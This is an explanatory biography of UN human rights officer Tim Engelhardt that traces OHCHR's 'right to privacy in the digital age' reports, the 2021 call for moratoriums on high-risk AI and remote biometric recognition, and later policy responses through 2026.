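# Tim Engelhardt, UN human rights officer on privacy and technology

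## His legal training, career and post at the UN Human Rights Office

Tim Engelhardt is a lawyer at the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the UN's permanent human rights staff, which is headquartered in Geneva. As a human rights officer, he works on how new technologies affect human rights, particularly privacy and free expression. People who write about artificial intelligence cite him mainly because he helped present the office's 2021 report on AI and privacy. He normally appears at public events as a UN employee, so his remarks there are hard to separate from the office's position.

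### Education and early career

Most public information about his career comes from two short, undated biographies, both titled *Tim Engelhardt*. One is on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. The other is from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

According to both sources, Engelhardt trained as a German and US lawyer. He holds a doctorate from Zurich University and an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, from Columbia Law School in New York. He co-founded the Humboldt Internet Law Clinic in Berlin, worked in private practice on information and communication technology, and held a post at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, before joining the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR).

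The OECD and ITU biographies describe his career in almost the same words. Someone probably adapted one text for both hosts, so the second biography is weak confirmation of the first. They differ only on his work at OHCHR. The OECD version lists freedom of opinion and expression, and privacy. The ITU version lists digital surveillance, free expression online, artificial intelligence and cybercrime. Surveillance is largely a privacy question, so the main additions are AI and cybercrime. Without dates, there is no way to tell whether his portfolio grew or each text was tailored to its audience.

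Neither biography gives the years of his degrees or jobs, the title or subject of his doctoral thesis, or the name of a law firm, and neither says what he did at WIPO. Being "trained as" a lawyer in two countries does not necessarily mean being admitted to the bar in both, and neither biography mentions a bar admission. Other people share his name, so a book or article signed "Tim Engelhardt" is not evidence of his views unless something else, such as a note on the author, connects it to the UN official.

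### The Humboldt Internet Law Clinic

The Humboldt Internet Law Clinic is the only step before Engelhardt's UN career with a firm date. Zohar Efroni (2012) named himself, Engelhardt and Professor Katharina de la Durantaye as its initiators in *The Humboldt Internet Law Clinic Launched*, a June 2012 post on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Teaching was to begin that autumn at Humboldt University in Berlin. Germany had only a few law clinics at the time and, by Efroni's account, none concentrated on technology or the internet.

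A law clinic teaches law students through real cases. According to the faculty's own description, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Humboldt Law Clinic*, students take on questions from civil society organisations, law firms and public agencies. Faculty staff supervise them and manage contact with those partners. The results go to people or organisations that need them. When the work amounts to legal advice, students do it with practising lawyers. The casework is tied to the ordinary curriculum and also raises strategic and moral questions that lectures seldom cover.

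Humboldt had opened its first clinic, on human rights, in the winter semester of 2010/11. A consumer law clinic followed in the summer of 2012 and the internet law clinic in the winter semester of 2012/13, which matches Efroni's announcement.

Much of the planned agenda was intellectual property: open licensing of software, the copyright status of software interfaces, 3D printing, technical locks on digital works, and a proposed new right for press publishers online. It also included online privacy and the relation between free speech and exceptions to copyright, the two topics closest to Engelhardt's later work. The agenda, together with his time at WIPO and in a technology practice, suggests that he came to human rights from internet and copyright law. No interview or statement of his own confirms this, and Efroni did not record which topics each founder taught.

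### His post, and what a human rights officer does

No public source gives the year in which Engelhardt joined OHCHR. He was there by 2021, for the AI report. Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns Impact Human Rights, Economy, And Day To Day Life* also gave his title as human rights officer, in coverage of a later OHCHR report. The latest dated evidence is OHCHR's *Data, AI, and Human Rights* (2025), a programme his office wrote for an event in Geneva on 9 April 2025, which lists him under the same title on a panel on data and AI governance. No document from 2026 appears to name him, and nothing points to a change of post, so he probably still holds the post in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

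A UN human rights officer's work varies greatly by location. University of Giessen's *Dr. Omar Fassatoui*, a biography of another UN human rights officer, describes experience in Tunisia and Mauritania dealing with governments and parliaments, helping with visits by UN experts, and training local activists. Officers who cover a theme at headquarters do more written work. They follow developments in their field, consult specialists, draft and comment on texts, and explain the office's position to diplomats and the press. Engelhardt's biographies suggest that he has this second kind of post.

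A UN human rights officer usually holds a mid-level professional post, below the section chiefs and directors, and does not have a policy-making rank. Engelhardt shares the title with at least one colleague who deals with technology. AI Standards Hub's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)* lists him and Michel Oliveira de Souza as human rights officers, alongside Peggy Hicks, who became director of the office's thematic division in January 2016. The UN Charter bars staff from taking instructions from any government, including their own.

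Neither biography gives his section within OHCHR. The most likely one is the Rule of Law and Democracy Section. *Simon Walker*, a profile of the section's chief from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, lists a brief covering the administration of justice, counter-terrorism, the death penalty, drug policy, conditions of detention, media freedom and the safety of journalists, democracy, transitional justice (how societies deal with past atrocities) and armed conflict. Privacy and AI are not listed, but they often come up in several of these subjects, since the police and security services are among the main users of surveillance technology and journalists are among its targets.

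### OHCHR, the Human Rights Council and the independent experts

Several UN bodies deal with human rights and they do not speak for one another, but news reports often attribute their statements simply to "the UN".

OHCHR is part of the UN Secretariat, the organisation's civil service. General Assembly resolution 48/141 created the post of High Commissioner in December 1993. In a submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, OHCHR cited the resolution as the source of its mandate to promote and protect all human rights for everyone. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, was High Commissioner in 2021, and Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer and long-serving UN official, has held the post since October 2022. In July 2026 the General Assembly extended his mandate by four years despite sharp criticism from the United States, Russia and Israel, as Vindobona's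 *Against the Resistance of the Superpowers* (2026) reported.

The Human Rights Council is made up of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. They debate, vote on resolutions and ask OHCHR for reports. People confuse the two bodies partly because OHCHR acts as the Council's secretariat. OHCHR's staff can recommend things that most of the Council's members would never vote for, and the Council can decline to act on those recommendations. Neither body can make binding law. Treaties bind the states that have ratified them, and an OHCHR report is an argument about what those treaties require.

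Special Rapporteurs are a third group, experts whom the Council appoints to follow a theme or a country. They are unpaid, are not OHCHR staff, and may criticise governments or the UN in their own names. The Council created such a post for privacy in 2015. Ten treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts, each monitor one of the main human rights treaties.

All of these bodies have taken up AI, and the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed centre for digital policy, has compiled their work. In 2018 the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression presented a report to the General Assembly on AI and the information people receive. In 2020 the Special Rapporteur on racism examined discrimination in the design and use of new technologies, and the treaty body on racial discrimination issued guidance on racial profiling by the police that covered algorithmic decisions. OHCHR, where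 Engelhardt works, published its own report on AI and privacy in 2021.

He is one of many people at OHCHR who work on digital questions. The office's B-Tech project advises technology companies on their human rights responsibilities, and the office has led work on guidance for the UN's own use of digital technology. It also published an open letter on the European Union's AI Act while the law was being negotiated and, in 2023, a study of border technologies with the University of Essex. The Geneva Internet Platform's account does not link him to any of this work.

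### The right to privacy and its three tests

The legal basis for most of this work is article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The article forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and entitles everyone to legal protection against it. States may therefore interfere with privacy only within limits, and disputes are almost always about where those limits lie.

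OHCHR applies three tests:

- Legality: the interference needs a basis in law, clear enough for people to know when the authorities may use it.
- Necessity: it must meet a real need in pursuit of a legitimate aim, such as solving a crime.
- Proportionality: the harm it does must not exceed what that aim can justify.

Suppose a thief takes a bicycle from the rack outside a railway station and the police want the camera footage. They need a law that lets them demand it. The footage must also be necessary, which it isn't if a guard saw the theft and knows who the thief is. If both conditions are met, an hour of footage of the rack may be proportionate. Running face recognition on every passenger for a month is not, even if it would find the bicycle.

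Only the first test is explicit in article 17, in the word "unlawful". The other two come from the interpretation of "arbitrary" by the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's treaty body, which is separate from the Human Rights Council. In a 1988 general comment, the Committee said that even an interference with a basis in law can be arbitrary, and that it must be reasonable in the circumstances. It went further in 1994 in *Toonen v. Australia*, a case about a Tasmanian law that criminalized sex between consenting men. The Committee interpreted "reasonable" to mean proportional to the end sought and necessary in the particular case, and found that the law violated article 17.

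The United States does not accept that step. In statements on UN privacy resolutions, it has maintained that the standard is "unlawful or arbitrary", as the text says, and that article 17 does not impose a separate duty of necessity and proportionality. Article 19 of the same treaty, on free expression, gives this argument some support because it spells out a necessity test and article 17 does not. But if article 17 banned only unlawful interference, a parliament could legalise any surveillance it liked, so "arbitrary" has to add something. The Committee's reading gives the word a definite meaning, and OHCHR works from that reading. The Committee's views carry authority, but it is not a court, and they do not bind states as a judgment would.

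The tests are hard to apply because they require facts that governments often keep secret. Digital Watch's *Expert workshop on the right to privacy in the digital age* records an OHCHR-related meeting at which Lorna McGregor, then director of the Human Rights Centre at the University of Essex, raised the lack of transparency about how states carry out surveillance and apply proportionality. Outsiders cannot weigh a system's harm against its purpose without knowing what it collects and about whom.

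Article 17 also binds only states, not the companies that build and sell much of the technology at issue. For companies, OHCHR relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually identifying and preventing the harm their products and operations may do to people's rights, and accounting publicly for what they have done. The principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them does not break international law, though a state can make due diligence a duty under its own law.

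## How the UN privacy reports are made, and what is known of his part

OHCHR has explained what it thinks the right to privacy requires mainly in five reports from 2014, 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2025, all titled "The right to privacy in the digital age". Staff write the reports, but they appear in the name of the High Commissioner or the office, so it is hard to tell what Engelhardt or any other officer contributed.

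### From resolution to debate

The Human Rights Council, not OHCHR, sets the subject of each report by adopting a resolution that a group of states has drafted. The resolution also sets the session at which the report is due. Sometimes the Council prescribes the method too. In resolution 34/7 of March 2017, it told OHCHR to hold an expert workshop before writing the report. OHCHR had a similar instruction for its report on AI (OHCHR, 2021).

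The office then gathers material, usually through a call for input, a notice with some questions, a deadline and an address. Governments, companies, campaign groups and academics can answer. For the 2018 report, OHCHR asked for answers by 9 April 2018, preferably no longer than 2,500 words, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call for inputs to a report*.

Staff draft the reports within a length limit, which affects what the reports cover. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018) lacked the space to cover the discriminatory effects of privacy violations on particular groups. Those effects became the whole subject of the 2025 report.

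UN conference services edit and translate the finished text. The High Commissioner or another official introduces it in the Council, where states and accredited organisations respond with short statements and questions. The Council does not vote on the report, but it may pass another resolution requesting a further one. OHCHR follows much the same process for other subjects. In April 2025, for example, the Council asked for consultations on the risks new technologies create for human rights defenders, and for a report on the results, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI submission to OHCHRs consultation on Protecting Human Rights Defenders*.

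### The 2025 report on discrimination

In resolution 54/21, the UN Human Rights Council (2023) noted that automated decisions made online can affect people's rights offline. It asked OHCHR to examine discrimination and unequal enjoyment of privacy in the collection and processing of data, and to report at its 57th session, in autumn 2024. A cash shortage at the UN Secretariat delayed the report by a year, to the 60th session. The cover of the official Spanish version, OHCHR's *El derecho a la privacidad en la era digital* (2025), shows the document number A/HRC/60/45 and the date 29 August 2025.

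The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that works on internet access and digital rights, was one of the groups that answered the call for input. Its submission, dated May 2025, reproduces OHCHR's questions (APC 2025). OHCHR asked for concrete examples of unequal privacy, including in the use of AI, and for their technological, economic, political or legal causes. It also asked about safeguards and about the effects on people, especially those who face several kinds of discrimination at once. The finished report follows nearly the same order, with examples by sector, then common causes, then recommendations. Whoever wrote the questions had probably settled much of the report's structure before any answers came in.

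The footnotes partly indicate which submissions the drafters used. OHCHR cited Privacy International, a London campaign group, on health apps whose data the police may obtain in places where abortion is a crime. It cited APC on the weak enforcement of data protection law in low-income markets. Most of the other submissions it cited came from rights groups and academics, and a few came from states such as Guatemala and Montenegro.

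The report uses a broad legal definition of discrimination. Treating people differently is discrimination if its purpose or effect is to impair their equal enjoyment of rights, unless there is a reasonable and objective justification. The harm need not be intended, which matters for software because its designers can often truthfully deny any intent. OHCHR described how a system that predicts crime from past arrests will send officers back to the neighbourhoods they policed most heavily before, where they make more arrests that seem to confirm the prediction. Deleting race from the data may not help, since a postcode or a first name can stand in for it. A single system can also affect millions of people, far more than one prejudiced official deals with.

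Some of the clearest examples are about welfare. Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 fraud notices from an automated unemployment insurance system and found that 93 percent involved no fraud. Elsewhere, farm workers lost access to aid because scanners could not read fingerprints worn down by decades of manual labour. OHCHR also said automation could help by simplifying applications and so reaching people who never claim the benefits they are entitled to.

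For this report, OHCHR relied on court rulings, official reviews, academic studies and submissions rather than its own measurements. Several of its strongest cases, including the Michigan one, date from 2019 or earlier, and newer systems may make fewer such errors. OHCHR accepted that developers may be able to fix the uneven accuracy of face recognition across skin tones. But it argued that other problems would remain, because states also use the technology to track protesters and tend to deploy surveillance against poor and marginalised communities. This part of its argument applies to accurate systems too.

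It therefore recommends that states give the police, migration authorities and security services no blanket exemptions from the rules, and that they buy data-driven products only if these meet non-discrimination standards. It also recommends that people without a digital identity have another way to get public services, and that states ban applications they cannot operate in line with human rights law.

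The easily found replies from the debate are friendly. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Interactive Dialogue on the Office of the High Commissioner's report on privacy*, Dutch diplomat Charlotte Marres aligned her country with the EU's position and welcomed the recommendations on regulation, enforcement and oversight. She asked how governments could stop working on these problems separately. She did not mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

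Organisations also spoke. In Humanists International's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2025), Greg Epstein endorsed the findings on predictive policing and the denial of benefits, then discussed blasphemy laws, one of his organisation's own causes. Neither he nor the other speaker challenged any of the findings.

### The reports of 2014, 2018 and 2022

The series began after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013. That December, the UN General Assembly asked for a report. OHCHR surveyed governments about their laws in February 2014, and the UN University ran a research project on surveillance and human rights law from November 2013 to March 2014, according to The Communication Initiative. The result was OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), numbered A/HRC/27/37. The American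 Society of International Law gives the release date as 18 July 2014 and quotes OHCHR's complaint of a "disturbing lack of governmental transparency" about surveillance. OHCHR also considered the mere existence of secret surveillance an interference with privacy, which matters because people can seldom prove that a secret programme targeted them.

The 2018 report, A/HRC/39/29, had the wider brief of setting out principles and good practice for states and companies. It began with a workshop in Geneva on 19 and 20 February 2018. OHCHR's *Expert workshop with the purpose of identifying and clarifying principles* (2018), a planning note, lists six sessions on topics from surveillance and encryption to biometric data and remedies for victims. Speakers included UN experts, campaigners, regulators and a Facebook manager. Digital Watch reported that the manager explained how the company handles government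 requests for user data. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, a research group at the University of Essex, took part and gave its account in *right to privacy in the digital age* (2018). It also sent in written material. OHCHR received 63 written submissions in all.

Much of the 2018 report is a list of what OHCHR thought privacy laws should require. It wanted organisations that process personal data to have a legal basis and a stated purpose, collect only the data they need, and keep it secure. It also wanted people to be able to see their data and correct mistakes. It asked that surveillance be governed by public and precise laws, based on reasonable suspicion, and approved in advance by an independent body, preferably a court. A separate body would oversee the surveillance after approval.

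OHCHR also endorsed the view that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never lawful, because authorities that collect everyone's messages cannot assess whether watching each person is necessary and proportionate. But in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong enough safeguards at every stage, though it found that the British system fell short.

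OHCHR's 2022 report, A/HRC/51/17, covers spyware, encryption and the monitoring of public places. Its main example is Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives the operator access to nearly everything on a phone. OHCHR cited 2021 investigations by journalists, who used a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers and forensic tests of infected phones. The investigations identified at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and over 600 politicians and officials as targets. The list included both potential and actual targets, so these figures are not a count of infected phones. NSO denied that it was a list of its customers' targets. OHCHR called for a moratorium on the sale and use of such hacking tools until safeguards exist. It also defended strong encryption and warned against the spread of surveillance in public places.

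### Did Engelhardt draft them?

No known source names Engelhardt or any other staff member as the drafter of any of the five reports. The biographies published by the OECD and the ITU mention the subjects he works on but no report.

Calls for input and workshop papers sometimes include a contact name that identifies the responsible officer. OHCHR's planning note for the 2018 workshop names no staff, and written contributions went to a shared mailbox. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Seminar on the right to privacy in the digital age*, a notice for another OHCHR meeting on privacy, also gives only a shared address.

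One clue is a faulty link in a footnote of the 2018 report, which accidentally includes a file path from OHCHR's internal server. The draft was in a folder labelled "ROLDS 2018", almost certainly for the Rule of Law and Democracy Section, inside subfolders for the text "as submitted" and "edited". Digital Watch's *Confidentiality of communications and privacy of data in the digital age* (2018) is consistent with this. It records that Nathalie Prouvez, then chief of that section, presented the report at an event in September 2018.

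Engelhardt most likely works in the same section, but this is weak evidence that he wrote the privacy reports. Placing him there because he deals with privacy, and then crediting him with the reports because he is there, would be circular. Other staff, such as his colleague Michel Oliveira de Souza, could also have written them.

The best evidence connecting him to the 2018 report is from November of that year. Digital Watch's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018) identifies him as a human rights officer at OHCHR and the moderator of a session on the report at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 OF #32 The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* (2018) lists OHCHR as the session's organiser and his colleague Asako Hattori as online moderator.

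The session focused on biometric data. A French regulator explained the EU's strict limits on its use, and an Indian lawyer described Aadhaar, the national identity system, which ran for about seven years before parliament passed a law to govern it. Digital Watch attributes no opinion to Engelhardt.

The earliest firm date for Engelhardt at OHCHR is 14 November 2018. The 2018 report is dated 3 August, a little over three months earlier. He may well have worked on it, since an office would normally ask someone familiar with a report to run a session about it. But he could also have arrived that autumn and taken over the subject from whoever wrote it.

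Engelhardt is less likely to have worked on the 2014 report, which OHCHR prepared between December 2013 and July 2014. He was helping to set up the law clinic in Berlin in 2012, and he worked in private practice and at WIPO before he joined OHCHR. He may have done some of that work before the clinic, however, so he could have joined OHCHR in time to contribute.

The timing fits better for the later reports. Engelhardt was at the office by the time of the 2021 and 2022 reports and was still there in April 2025, a month before APC sent its submission. His post and these dates are consistent with a role in the reports, but they don't show who wrote the text.

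His public appearances, including his part in presenting the 2021 report, do not settle the matter either. UN News' *UN rights official cites ‘clear need’ for vigilance on issue of privacy* (2014) reported that Flavia Pansieri, then Deputy High Commissioner, opened the Council's 2014 debate, but this does not prove that she wrote the report. The inference is somewhat stronger for a mid-level officer, because an office usually sends one who knows the subject and can answer questions about it, whereas a deputy head speaks because of her rank. Engelhardt therefore probably contributed to the reports from 2021 on, and he may have drafted large parts of them.

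Even if Engelhardt drafted a report, the text would not be a reliable guide to his own opinions, because colleagues comment on the draft, senior officials approve it, and the published position is the office's.

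## The 2021 report on artificial intelligence and what he said about it

The best-known recommendation in OHCHR's 2021 report on AI and privacy (A/HRC/48/31) is a temporary halt on high-risk AI systems. Several news stories described it as broader than it was.

### The mandate and the delay

The Human Rights Council asked for the report in resolution 42/15. *United Nations*, a summary of the report by Cocito and De Hert, dates the resolution to 26 September 2019. The Council told OHCHR to hold an expert seminar on how AI could affect privacy without proper safeguards, and to report at the 45th session, in autumn 2020. The seminar took place online on 27 and 28 May 2020, but the report did not appear until the 48th session, in September 2021. OHCHR gave no reason for the postponement, though the pandemic is an obvious guess. The drafters also missed the new deadline, this time so that they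 could include the latest information.

No definition of AI is generally accepted, so OHCHR used a loose one. It covers technologies that let computers assist with particular tasks or take them over from people. The report came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and the systems it covers mostly sort, score, rank or recognise people.

### How AI systems use personal data

AI systems usually need large data sets, often about people, so companies and governments have a reason to collect as much data as they can. Data brokers merge and share this data, largely out of public view. Merging is a risk in itself, because matching two data sets without names can sometimes reveal who the people in them are. Data kept for years may also go out of date or be used for a purpose nobody originally intended.

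OHCHR was also concerned about inference. With the right data, an analyst can estimate how many residents of a neighbourhood attend a certain place of worship or when they go to sleep, and can use software to guess an individual's health or politics. A law that protects only the information people hand over would not cover these inferences. OHCHR suggested that legislators limit what organisations may infer and consider giving people a right to a meaningful explanation and a right to object to fully automated decisions.

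These inferences are probabilities, and some are wrong. A system with a small error rate in tests can harm thousands of people once a government applies it to a whole population. Some tools do not work at all. OHCHR cited an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, which found that none was fit for clinical use. People often cannot find out why a system was wrong about them, partly because the models are hard to interpret and partly because agencies and companies keep them secret.

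### Harms in four sectors

The first sector is policing, security and border control. Forecasting tools use arrest records, social media posts or travel data to mark places and people as risky. OHCHR argued that a prediction alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, which police normally need for a search or an arrest. It was harsher about software meant to read emotions from faces, because researchers have found only a weak link between expressions and feelings, and expressions vary between cultures. Police who used such software to judge whether a suspect was lying would put the suspect's right to a fair trial at risk.

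The report's main example from public services is a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court banned for infringing the right to privacy. Authorities used the system on low-income and minority neighbourhoods, combining previously separate records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. This case is different from the childcare benefits scandal.

Employers use software to monitor staff and to choose whom to hire or dismiss. During the pandemic, this monitoring spread into people's homes. Consent is a poor safeguard because employees may have to give up privacy to keep their jobs. A handful of social media companies hold profiles of billions of people and use them to decide what each person sees. Some platforms suggested violent offenders to their victims as possible friends.

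The evidence for these harms is uneven. A court examined the Dutch system, but the report's example of a hiring algorithm that favours white middle-aged men is hypothetical, and several other passages rely on submissions from campaign groups. OHCHR called the report a snapshot and listed health, education, housing and financial services as areas that needed more work.

### One ban and two moratoriums

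As a general principle, OHCHR said that legal requirements should become stricter as the risk to human rights rises. It recommended three measures for the most dangerous uses.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law, such as governments giving people social scores, or systems that group people on discriminatory grounds | It has no end date |
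| General moratorium | The sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights | When adequate safeguards are in place |
| Biometric moratorium | The use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces | When authorities can show that it meets privacy and data protection standards and has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination, and when states have carried out OHCHR's 2020 recommendations on technology at protests |

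Under the biometric moratorium, authorities such as the police would have to show that a system was acceptable before using it, without anyone first having to prove harm. The general moratorium also covers sales, so it would affect companies that export surveillance tools their own governments never use.

News coverage tended to merge the three. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) opened with a call for moratoriums on AI systems and left out the words "high risk". Michigan Public's *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights*, reprinted from the US broadcaster NPR, did the same. It also claimed that Bachelet had suggested AI's harms outweigh its benefits. Her quoted words do not support that. She called AI a possible "force for good" and said its power to serve people was "undeniable".

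The general moratorium has a weakness, though, because OHCHR never defined "high risk". It listed sectors for lawmakers to deal with first, including policing, welfare, employment, health care, education and finance, but it set no threshold and did not say who would decide when a safeguard was adequate. The moratorium could therefore stop a lot of useful medical software or very little at all, depending on how broadly the term is read.

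Most of the other recommendations are about AI that stays in use. OHCHR wanted human decision-makers wherever harm is likely, public registers of the most sensitive systems, and published impact assessments. It also told governments to avoid systems that auditors cannot properly examine if those systems could seriously harm people's rights.

### Live face recognition in a city square

Suppose the police want to use live face recognition in a square that 20,000 people cross each day. Cameras pick out every face. Software turns each one into a string of numbers, compares it with a watchlist, and alerts an officer when the match is close enough.

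The test of legality requires a law that sets out in detail who may go on the watchlist, where the cameras may operate and how long the police may keep the data. A general power to prevent crime is not enough. In 2020, Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a case on this point against South Wales Police over its use of the technology. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, whose privacy tests closely resemble those under article 17.

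To show necessity, the police need a specific aim. Finding a murder suspect who is probably in the area would qualify, but "making the square safer" is too vague to test. OHCHR also expects the state to check that the measure can achieve its aim and that nothing less invasive would work as well. For example, if detectives know where the suspect lives, they can wait for him there instead.

Proportionality is harder, because the system scans everyone in the square and the police suspect almost none of them of anything. If the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000, it produces 20 false alerts a day. If two wanted people also cross the square and the software spots both, 20 of the 22 alerts are wrong, or about 91 percent. With one false match in 300,000 faces, there would be a false alert about once every 15 days, and this part of the problem would nearly disappear. But the police could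 still record who attends a rally. OHCHR also wants states to consider the surveillance they already have, so a square full of ordinary cameras makes the new system harder to justify.

Not all judges weigh the harm to a crowd as OHCHR does. In the Bridges case, the court considered the police's use of the system proportionate. The effect on Bridges was slight, and the judges did not accept that it carried more weight because thousands of other people were affected in the same way. OHCHR's concern is largely about those thousands, who may stay away from a protest if the police can identify everyone there. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to this view in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The Moscow police had used face recognition to help arrest a man after he staged a peaceful solo protest in the metro, and the court found a violation. But his offence was trivial, so the judgment does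 not settle how police may use face recognition to investigate serious crimes such as murder.

A one-day search for a dangerous suspect would have a fair chance of passing all three tests if a judge approved it and the police immediately deleted everyone else's data, but permanent scanning for petty offenders would not. Under the moratorium, the police could do neither until they had met its conditions.

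### Objections to a moratorium

Most critics of a halt were arguing about face recognition in general, not OHCHR's report. One common objection is that the technology has become accurate enough. Stevens (2021), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Our Human Rights?*, cited a 2019 British study as showing that 81 percent of the suspects flagged by the London police's system were innocent. The figure comes from Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct, which does not show that the other 34 people were innocent. The police calculated an error rate of about 0.1 percent by dividing the false alerts by all the faces scanned. Both figures can be right because they have different denominators, as in the example of the square.

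Accuracy has improved greatly since then. The London force reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025, which weakens the case for a moratorium based on error alone. However, eight of the ten alerts were about Black people. The sample is tiny, but OHCHR's condition on discrimination is separate from its condition on accuracy. Better accuracy also does not resolve the concern about tracking, as OHCHR argued again in 2025.

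Governments have mostly objected on security grounds. In June 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live biometric identification in public places. National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, for example to find missing children or prevent a terrorist attack. Campaigners replied that even a rare exception requires the cameras and databases to be in place, and that a later government could permit more uses. Better software will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how far to trust future lawmakers.

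Some scholars think a moratorium is too weak. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who write on privacy in the United States, want an outright ban on face recognition because they believe that it is too useful for oppression and that regulation would only make it normal. OHCHR's moratorium would let the police use the technology once they met the conditions, which Hartzog and Selinger want to prevent.

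### The press conference of 15 September 2021

OHCHR launched the report at a briefing in Geneva at 2 p.m. on 15 September 2021. Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy of the office's press notice, and UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021) both list two speakers, Peggy Hicks and Tim Engelhardt. Both give Engelhardt's section as Rule of Law and Democracy.

UN News published the fullest account of his remarks. Engelhardt called the situation "dire" and said it had "not improved over the years but has become worse". He welcomed some developments but warned that "we don't think we will have a solution in the coming year". He seems to have been speaking for the office when he said "we". But he wanted work on one to start immediately, and warned that otherwise many people around the world would pay dearly. Hicks added that the issue was "not about the risks in future, but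 the reality today".

Two retellings contain errors. Stevens quotes him as saying that the situation had become "much worse", but UN News and Michigan Public both have "worse". Stevens and Michigan Public probably took the quotation from UN News. Michigan Public calls him "UNHRC's human rights officer", but UNHRC usually means the Human Rights Council, not OHCHR.

It is also unclear what Engelhardt meant when, according to UN News, he welcomed "the European Union's agreement to strengthen the rules on control". Stevens took this to mean that the EU had agreed to tighten control of AI, but it had not. The AI Act was then only a proposal, which the European Commission had published that April, and OHCHR's own report described it as one. Engelhardt may have meant export controls. A revised EU regulation with stricter rules on exporting surveillance technology had taken effect on 9 September,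 six days before the briefing, and OHCHR's report called for strong controls of that kind. UN Geneva's page links to an audio recording but has no transcript to check the wording against.

### What followed

Engelhardt was right that there would be no solution within a year, though this was a safe prediction. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. His claim that things had become worse is harder to check, because the published quotations include no measure or starting date.

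The Act's bans partly match what OHCHR asked for. They cover social scoring and systems that use biometric data to infer things like race or political opinions. They cover emotion recognition only at work and in education, so police can still use it under stricter rules, although that use worried OHCHR. Police may use live biometric identification in public places only to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent a serious and imminent threat, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

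The Act has no equivalent of the general moratorium. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet its requirements, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those requirements. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding AI laws. But it complained that "the exceptions are broad", according to ReliefWeb.

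OHCHR returned to the subject in report A/HRC/62/33, dated 18 June 2026 according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The UN Human Rights Council had mandated the report in resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). This time OHCHR concentrated on states' duty to carry out human rights due diligence. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that OHCHR derived the duty from older international law, including an arbitration over smoke that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. A state is responsible for harm it could have foreseen. Since researchers have documented biased and faulty systems for years, governments can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk.

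In practice, the result resembles the 2021 measures. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that states should not deploy certain systems, or should prohibit particular uses, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. OHCHR named policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military as areas that may need stronger limits. It also covered AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence and interact with one another. García Salamanca criticizes OHCHR for leaving enforcement largely unexplored. She says it ended by inviting states to use its advisory services and proposed no binding way to make them comply.

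Türk went further in a speech to the Council on 7 September 2026, warning that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" and calling for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety, Raja (2026) reported in *UN*. He wanted countries "hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" to unite around "agreed red lines", according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He also asked for independent verification of AI safety and promised to write to AI companies, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations vie to shape* (2026) reported. Hicks had stressed present harms over future risks in 2021, while Türk warned about both the future of humanity and the "almost unlimited power over AI" held by a handful of men.

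The Council's response was milder. On 6 October 2026 it adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The Council called on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, allowing for different national contexts and capacities. That leaves governments far more room than a ban or moratorium would. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways.

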